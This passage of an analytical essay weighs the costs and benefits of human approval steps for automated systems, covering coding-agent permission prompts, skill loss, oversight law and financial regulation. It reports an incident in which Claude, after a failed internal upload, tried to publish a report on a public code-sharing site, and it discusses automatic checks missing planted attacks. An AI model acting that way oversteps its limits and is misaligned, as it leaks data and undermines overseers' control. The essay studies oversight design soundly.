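Even so, barcode alerts apparently led staff to change what they were doing 23,828 times in a year, or nearly four times for every 1,000 checks. Some switched to the right drug, for example. Koppel and colleagues didn't measure how many errors the workarounds caused, and some workarounds may have helped patients who needed a drug urgently. They recommend making the proper procedure easier than the workaround, and doubt that more rules would help. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a more recent review, also found that a poor fit between the technology and clinical work easily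 undermines the benefits.

### Coding agents that stop asking

Coding agents let users switch off the approval gate, so users don't need to disguise a workaround. In Claude Code, for example, users can write a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule by June 2026, and that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

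A narrow rule can be sensible, such as one that lets an agent list the files in a folder without asking, because that prompt protects nobody. But 5 per cent had a rule that allowed any command, and another 43 per cent had one that allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python. The second kind of rule also permits almost anything, since a Python script can delete files or send them to another computer. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. Even if they are percentages only of users with rules, about half of those users had in effect given up approving commands.

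Anthropic also found that 62 per cent of users had at least once bypassed the prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a command. The prompts were bypassed from the start in 25 per cent of interactive sessions, which is a better guide to regular use. Some of those sessions may have run in isolated environments where an agent could do little damage.

An approval gate protects only the sessions in which it is switched on. Suppose reviewers catch 60 per cent of the bad actions they review, but users bypass the gate in a quarter of sessions. If bad actions are equally common in all sessions, the overall catch rate is 0.75 × 0.6, or 45 per cent. Now suppose a stricter gate raises reviewers' catch rate to 70 per cent but annoys so many users that they bypass it in half of sessions. The overall rate falls to 35 per cent.

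To limit the damage from broad rules, Anthropic made its auto mode ignore them, so that an AI model still checks the commands. Anthropic also designed this check never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside site, even if the user wants them. But the old rules return if the user leaves auto mode.

### Why automation wears down its human backup

Reviewers who don't bypass the human step may still get worse at it. The classic explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which examined industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator took over if something went wrong.

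Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a computer may perform like a beginner. Beginners tend to overshoot in both directions when bringing a process to a new level, while a practised operator can do it smoothly with a few adjustments. The operator also usually has to take over when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than ordinary running.

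Knowledge fades too, because people most easily remember what they use often. Operators also learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching can't replace that experience. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would never acquire those skills.

An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Operators who controlled a process by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to develop that feel.

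If a company installs a computer because it weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster and more precisely, the operator can't verify each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", which is too strong when the operator knows something the computer doesn't.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training should teach general problem-solving. Operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. Managers will also find the expense of training hardest to justify for these systems.

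### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen, but the doctor still has to look for those it misses. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied whether doctors got worse at finding adenomas without AI after they started using it.

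The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI in late 2021, it turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

| | Before AI was introduced | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
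|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

But something other than AI might explain the drop in the detection rate. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The detection rate was lower than before even with the AI on (last column), which adds to the doubt, because a change in patients could have lowered both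 later rates. Doctors might also have become less attentive on all days, though the difference between the first and last columns could be due to chance.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reduced attention might also affect trials of AI. In the later period, AI appears to raise the detection rate from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent, but the rate with AI looks no better than the rate doctors achieved before they had used it. If doctors in other trials also did worse without AI because they were used to having it, those trials overstated its benefit.

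Advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about six per 100 examinations, but they are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest change. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence that AI had made clinicians worse at working without it.

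A Norwegian follow-up did not find a lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
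|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it. The experienced doctors' results are still compatible with a moderate decline, and three of the less experienced doctors did at most 25 examinations each in the last phase.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear after AI is removed. If so, the Polish doctors may have relaxed their attention rather than lost their skill. A temporary lapse would still matter if the software failed. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the AI, since it didn't improve their results.

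Other studies are more reassuring, but their evidence is weaker. Pedersen and colleagues describe research by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI didn't decline over three years, though the doctors' growing experience may have hidden a loss of skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. The study had only six doctors, but it is some evidence against the fear that beginners who train with AI never learn to work without it.

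### Skill loss among people who supervise agents

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A programmer who lets an agent write code gets less practice and knows less about the code that needs review. Someone who uses an agent to work in an unfamiliar programming language may never learn enough to recognise the agent's mistakes.

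They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train many AI systems on people's responses, which may include whether users approved an agent's work. If tired users approve anything that reads well, training could reward confident, easily skimmed summaries over accurate ones. Those summaries would make careful review harder, leading to more careless approvals in the next round of training data.

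The loop is plausible, but the paper does not measure it in a working product. Much of its evidence on skill also concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who review an AI's work. Reviewing is also practice, so a programmer who carefully reads an agent's code every day might become slower at writing code but better at finding faults in it. The argument applies more clearly to someone who approves code without reading it, because they practise neither skill.

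Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan that the person must keep track of. They add that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects. Their reply shows that adapting may be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

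Their remedies include regular work without AI, moving people between assisted and unassisted tasks, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. A missed error could lead to a break or more training for the reviewer. They warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge staff performance.

### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

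Organisations can come to depend on a reviewer's presence even if the reviewer catches few errors. Uber, for example, ran its test car in Tempe with Volvo's emergency braking switched off and relied on the operator to intervene. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that laws can encourage a similar dependence.

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and compared them with research on how people use algorithms' advice. Green argues that an agency that doesn't trust an algorithm to decide alone counts on officials to correct its errors, but that people often defer to wrong recommendations and override right ones. The flaws therefore remain, while the official's presence reassures the public and gives the agency's leaders someone to blame. Green concludes that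 an agency should improve such an algorithm or stop using it.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it can't change a sentence, and that if it can, the court's concerns about errors and bias still apply. This objection undermines the court's reasoning about Loomis's sentence, but it is weaker against letting judges use scores at all, because evidence can reasonably tip a close case without deciding it alone.

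In another example, police in Detroit arrested a Black man for a crime he hadn't committed after a facial recognition system matched him to it. The technology companies blamed the officers for relying on the match, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. At that rate, officers would have had to reject 24 of every 25 matches from a system they had not chosen.

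Green's claim that people can't reliably oversee algorithms is too broad. About 10 per cent of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did better than the algorithm, and people classifying bird photographs corrected more of an AI's errors than they introduced. Green also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. It is more defensible to say that an agency shouldn't assume its own staff can oversee an algorithm until it has tested them.

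The claim that oversight policies legitimise bad algorithms is harder to test. Green shows that officials use human oversight to defend their systems, but not that they would have given up the systems without it. Sele and Chugunova's experiment offers slight support, because people chose an algorithm more often when they could adjust its recommendations. But wider use is harmful only if officials would make better decisions without the algorithm. Even a flawed algorithm may improve an official's decisions, as AI did for people on average in Vaccaro and colleagues' review.

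Green doesn't propose leaving algorithms to decide alone, but would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would also have to review and approve the plan. People would have months to examine test results, instead of seconds to examine one case. But an agency could write a justification as mechanically as an official signs a form, and few members of the public have the time or expertise to notice.

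### How a nominal reviewer can avoid the law

Of the 41 policies, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Regulators don't accept adding a nominal reviewer as a way to escape such a rule. The European data protection authorities say in their joint guidance that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the UK regulator says that a decision someone has merely rubber-stamped still falls under Article 22.

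According to Green, both also treat very frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its decisions. This gives reviewers of an accurate system a reason to override some correct decisions in order to look independent.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed part of the gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants could lack protection, because the agency would not count as having made a decision and the bank could not explain how the agency calculated the score.

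A company that supplies a decisive score therefore can't avoid Article 22 just because an employee of its customer gives the final answer. But the ruling set no precise test for "draws strongly", so the score may fall outside the Article if the lender gives real weight to other evidence. Even where the Article applies, its exceptions can permit the decision.

New York City's law on hiring algorithms, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, has a similar gap. Employers that use certain tools to screen candidates must get a yearly independent audit for bias, publish a summary and notify applicants. But the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose managers treat the score as one of several equally important factors needs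 no audit, and employers judge for themselves whether their managers do this.

Few employers have published audits. In 2024, Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their managers' involvement exempted them. An outsider can't distinguish these employers from ones that ignored the rule.

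Weak enforcement probably contributed too. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. Extending the law to every tool that influences hiring, as Canada's directive does for federal decisions, would remove the advantage of adding a nominal reviewer. The city would still need to find out which employers use the tools.

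## When a human step is worth its cost

Whether New York's hiring law applies depends on how much a person contributes to a decision, which is a separate question from whether that contribution is worthwhile. A company can judge whether an approval gate is worthwhile by comparing the damage a reviewer prevents with the time and good work lost to the review.

### A rule for a single action

Asking for approval is worthwhile if, for the average action,

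base rate × catch rate × loss avoided > wrongful blocks × cost of each + labour + delay.

The left side is the expected damage the reviewer prevents. "Wrongful blocks" means only the share of actions the reviewer wrongly refuses, because delay already includes good actions that go ahead after a wait.

Suppose a coding agent asks a developer to approve a command. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, so take that as the catch rate. Assume that a bad command does $10,000 of damage if it runs, and that the developer costs $60 an hour and spends ten seconds on each prompt, or about 17 cents. Leaving out wrongful blocks and delay for the moment, the result depends on the base rate:

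| Share of commands that are bad | Damage prevented per prompt | Cost of reading | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.36 | $0.17 | Gain of $1.19 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.14 | $0.17 | Loss of $0.03 |

Only the catch rate comes from an experiment. A company would need to replace the assumed loss, base rates, wage and reading time with its own figures. With the figures used here, the prompt breaks even when about one command in 8,200 is bad.

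The other costs make the prompt harder to justify. Claude Code users reject about 3 per cent of prompts. If nearly all the rejected commands were harmless and each refusal wasted five minutes of the developer's time, these refusals would add an average of 15 cents to the cost of each prompt. If the agent also waited an average of five minutes for an answer, at a cost to the project of $30 an hour, the delay would add another $2.50.

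| Costs included | Cost per prompt | Break-even base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | $0.17 | 1 in 8,200 |
| Reading and wrongful blocks | $0.32 | 1 in 4,300 |
| Reading, wrongful blocks and delay | $2.82 | 1 in 480 |

A prompt is therefore cheap when the developer is already watching the screen, and can be very expensive when the agent is working overnight.

Reading each prompt carefully is worth the cost when bad commands are fairly common or very damaging, but otherwise it loses more money than a quick glance. If a developer spent a full minute on each prompt and caught 70 per cent of bad commands, each review would cost $1. At a base rate of one bad command in 1,000, it would prevent an average of $7 of damage, for a net gain of $6, compared with $1.19 for a quick glance. At one in 10,000, it would prevent only 70 cents of damage, for a net loss of 30 cents.

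The rule also leaves out any effect that prompts have on one another. In Anthropic's experiment, the catch rate fell to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, which would move the first table's break-even point to about one in 3,000. If fatigue caused that decline, a prompt that is barely worthwhile on its own can do harm by making the developer less careful with the next one.

### What a person adds to an automatic check

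If an automatic check examines each command first, the value of human review depends on how many of the check's misses the reviewer catches. Anthropic's check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Testers refused 6 of those 116, or about 5 per cent.

With one bad command in 1,000, the prompt in the example prevented $1.36 of damage when it was the only protection. After the check, it prevents

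0.001 × 6/1,053 × $10,000 = $0.057,

or about 6 cents, roughly a third of the cost of reading it. More than one command in 340 would have to be bad before the prompt paid for itself.

Six commands are a small basis for a policy, and allowing for chance, testers like these might catch anywhere from 2 to 11 per cent of the check's misses. Developers who saw a prompt only occasionally might also do much better than the testers. If they caught half of the misses, the prompt would prevent 55 cents of damage and be worth having. They are most likely to catch that many when they know something the check doesn't take into account, for example that the finance team still uses a database labelled "old".

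Money spent on reviewers could instead go towards improving the check. In a two-week trial, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the check more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so neither figure applies to everyday use.

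### Ways to ask less often

A developer can approve a plan instead of every command that carries it out. If a plan covers 50 commands and takes two minutes to read, reviewing it costs $2, while reviewing each command for ten seconds costs $8.33 in total. Claude Code users reject plans more often than single commands, which is some evidence that they pay more attention to plans.

This design's weakness is that an agent may depart from the plan. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A plan would probably have listed the upload but not the fallback. The automatic check blocked the action and asked the user what to do next, which is a better use of a person's time than asking about every upload.

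Payments raise the same choice. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, says that most people who use AI agents for shopping still complete the purchase themselves. Companies are working to automate that step, so that someone could tell an agent to "refill my fridge". A shopper might approve a weekly budget and a list of shops instead of each item. Breeden points out that regulators and industry still have to settle how people consent to many transactions at once and who is liable for mistaken ones.

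Another option is to show the prompt only when the possible loss is large. If people catch 13.6 per cent of bad commands and one command in 10,000 is bad, a ten-second prompt is worth its cost only when the possible loss exceeds about $12,000. Making an action reversible can remove the need for a prompt. If a backup cuts the loss from $10,000 to $100, the prompt is worthwhile only when more than about one command in 80 is bad.

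Arithmetic supports this design more than experiments do, and the design depends on recognising high stakes in advance. The wording of a command may not be enough to identify them. Sending code to a company's private repository is routine, but sending the same code to a public one can be a serious leak. Anthropic says its check now looks up whether the repository is public or private. It also looks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it.

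Having a person review a sample of decisions after the system has acted avoids delay. The EDPS considers this practical where there are too many decisions to review individually, but warns that the harm may already have happened and that people outside the sample may never learn of an error. Suppose a benefits system decides 1,000 cases a day and a fault affects 1 per cent of them. A reviewer who reads 50 random cases a day, and recognises the fault when it appears, has a 92 per cent chance of finding it within five days. By then the fault will have affected about 50 people.

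Reviewing only a sample of decisions may be acceptable if the agency can later pay people what it owes them, but not if the decision was to arrest them. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system is unsure, and making sure the sample covers different groups of people. The agency also has to act on what it finds, so someone needs the authority to stop a faulty system without waiting for the next quarterly review.

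A time limit with a safe default reduces delay while still allowing a human to review an action before it happens. This has worked well for the F-16's ground-avoidance system, whose default is a single well-tested manoeuvre. An agent could move on to other work if nobody answers within a minute, provided the unfinished step can wait. Where no default is safe, as for a driverless car stopped at a dark junction, reducing the number of questions sent to humans helps more, as Waymo did after the blackout.

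Some actions are so rarely legitimate that a system can refuse them without asking anyone. This takes no reviewer's time, so the main drawback is that some legitimate requests are refused. Suppose one attempt in 20 to delete a live database is a mistake that would cost $10,000, and that staff need five minutes to do a legitimate deletion by hand. Blocking every attempt prevents an average of $500 of damage per attempt and wastes less than $5 of labour.

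Citigroup's trading error is good evidence for a fixed limit on extreme orders, while the Philadelphia trial shows the risk of blocking actions that are sometimes urgent. Users can get round Claude Code's strictest blocks by leaving auto mode or running the command themselves. These steps still let a user make the dangerous choice, but they are harder to take by reflex than clicking "allow". Anthropic also lets organisations add their own blocks.

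### A step with an end date

A company can also adopt an approval gate for a limited period, measure the share of bad requests it catches, and decide whether to keep it. This requires planting bad requests, as Anthropic did. Airport security does something similar with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells the screener whether they caught or missed each one. The EDPS recommends such exercises for people who oversee automated decisions, both to keep them alert and to measure their performance.

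The test can be small. If reviewers caught 14 of 100 planted requests, their true catch rate for requests of that kind would probably be between 9 and 22 per cent. That is precise enough to show that the gate is a poor defence, but not to show whether a redesign has raised the rate from 14 to 18 per cent. The company also needs to estimate the base rate, which it can do by having someone thoroughly examine a random sample of real actions.

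A low catch rate is a reason to end the step or redesign it. If the law requires the step, the legislature could make the requirement expire on a set date unless someone shows that it works. But this would give companies that dislike the requirement a reason to run the step badly until then, so someone other than those companies should measure how well it works.

### The surgical checklist

Even a well-measured trial result may not hold when the step becomes mandatory. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist requires an operating team to pause before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Team members confirm details aloud, such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation.

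*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) describes how researchers worked with local teams to introduce the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compares more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, performed in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist.

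| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-hospital study: deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Eight-hospital study: complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario: deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Ontario: complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death ran from 20 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher. The checklist may therefore have saved some lives there, but the result is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which deaths fell by nearly half.

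Part of the difference may be that Ontario's patients were less likely to die to begin with, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. The eight-hospital study also had no control group, and other improvements made at the same time could have inflated its results. A team can also tick every box on a checklist without stopping to talk. In an editorial on the Ontario study, the patient safety researcher Lucian Leape suggested that another explanation was that many teams probably weren't really using the checklist, even though their hospitals reported that they were.

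The two studies can't show how much each explanation contributes, but all the explanations could apply to an approval gate that works well in a pilot. The pilot may take place where errors are common, with reviewers who know that researchers are interested in the outcome. After the company extends the gate to every office, it should plant bad requests again to measure the new catch rate instead of relying on the pilot's.

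### What regulators now say

Officials increasingly doubt that requiring human oversight is enough. The European Data Protection Supervisor wrote in 2025 that adding a human to a decision does not by itself improve outcomes, and called for common standards for measuring how well oversight works. One of its examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and matched tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments. Employees were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but management set targets that rewarded issuing more of them, and many notices went out without proper review.

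The EDPS also argues that some systems are too flawed for a human reviewer to fix, such as software meant to recognise job applicants' emotions. It wants institutions to evaluate and approve systems publicly before using them, much as Green proposes.

Financial officials are more concerned with whether people can keep up. Breeden said in June 2026 that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent is "unlikely to be realistic", and that finance may need more sophisticated frameworks for governance and accountability. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called this a potential shift, because the Bank of England had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient. A month earlier, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation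 internationally, thought it more important to retain overall accountability.

Under guidance the FSB drafted in June, a bank's board would set limits on the use of AI and hold senior managers to account for how the bank adopts it. The bank would record who is responsible for each use and pilot systems before relying on them. Some banks already certify an AI agent for use within defined boundaries, so people review the agent and its permitted uses as a whole.

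The FSB's draft still includes human oversight among its twelve practices, as Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) notes. The draft also suggests that a board might forbid fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business. The final version came out in October, according to the Bank of Japan's *金融安定理事会による最終報告書「AIの責任ある導入に関する健全な実務慣行」の公表について*.

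Financial companies have argued for a similar view. At meetings summarised by the Bank of England (2026), several participants wanted risk management to put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems can do. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of an industry and academic group said a human in the loop may not be practical in every context. They suggested wargaming, or simulating bad outcomes and unexpected inputs to see how a system responds. Companies would save money if regulators required fewer human steps, so their support is weaker evidence than the officials' doubts.

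Breeden's argument about scale and speed is convincing for automated trading, but less so for a large business loan that takes weeks to arrange. Accountability also differs from approval. A manager who answers for a payment system has good reason to test it and give reviewers enough time, but won't be there to stop a particular transfer at three in the morning. If that transfer could ruin a customer, the bank may still need to limit its size or have a person confirm it.

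### Where approval gates still make sense

The case for an approval gate is strong when a system is new and nobody knows how often it errs. Suppose a company thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that one command in 10,000 is bad, and a 10 per cent chance that a serious fault makes it one in 100. On average, about 11 commands in 10,000 would be bad. At the testers' catch rate and with a $10,000 loss from each bad command, a prompt would prevent an average of $1.48 of damage, far more than the 17 cents it costs to read. The gate is therefore worth having even though the system is probably safe enough not to need it.

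To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one command in 8,200 is bad, the company would need about 24,500 commands in a row without a bad one. Reading that many prompts would take 68 hours and cost about $4,100, less than half the cost of a single bad command. But a developer who overlooks most bad commands can't confirm that there were none, so somebody also has to check what the commands did.

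A human step can also be worth its cost when an action is irreversible. A command that could do $10 million of damage justifies a ten-second prompt even if only one in a million such commands is bad, because the expected benefit is again $1.36. Average costs also understate the danger to a company that such a loss would bankrupt, since it wouldn't survive to collect the savings from skipping prompts. When a decision could kill someone, few people would skip the prompt to save a few cents of labour, though they should still want to know whether the prompt works.

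Approval gates can also protect against errors that many machines make at once. If an automated check misses 11 per cent of dangerous commands, it may be missing every command of one kind, for every customer, until somebody notices. An update can fix such a flaw everywhere in a day, but it can also introduce one. Anthropic strengthened its check after Apollo's attacks. On a separate test set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught.

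Finance faces this risk on a larger scale. Breeden warned that AI agents might respond to the same trigger in the same way and amplify a market shock. The Bank and other institutions are testing which features of an agent's design cause such herding. Breeden also raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market. Members of the industry group warned that related errors could also spread gradually between companies and become visible only when someone compares them. A reviewer at one bank would be unlikely to recognise that pattern, so approval gates don't solve the whole problem.

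Even poor reviewers have some value as a group, because they don't all miss the same things. Suppose the automatic check lets through a new kind of dangerous command, and each developer who sees it has only a 5 per cent chance of refusing it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of the first 50 developers will refuse is 92 per cent. That refusal helps the others only if it reaches someone who can investigate the command and block it everywhere. A company could keep approval gates in only a random sample of sessions, and change the sample often enough that nobody sees so many prompts that they stop reading them.
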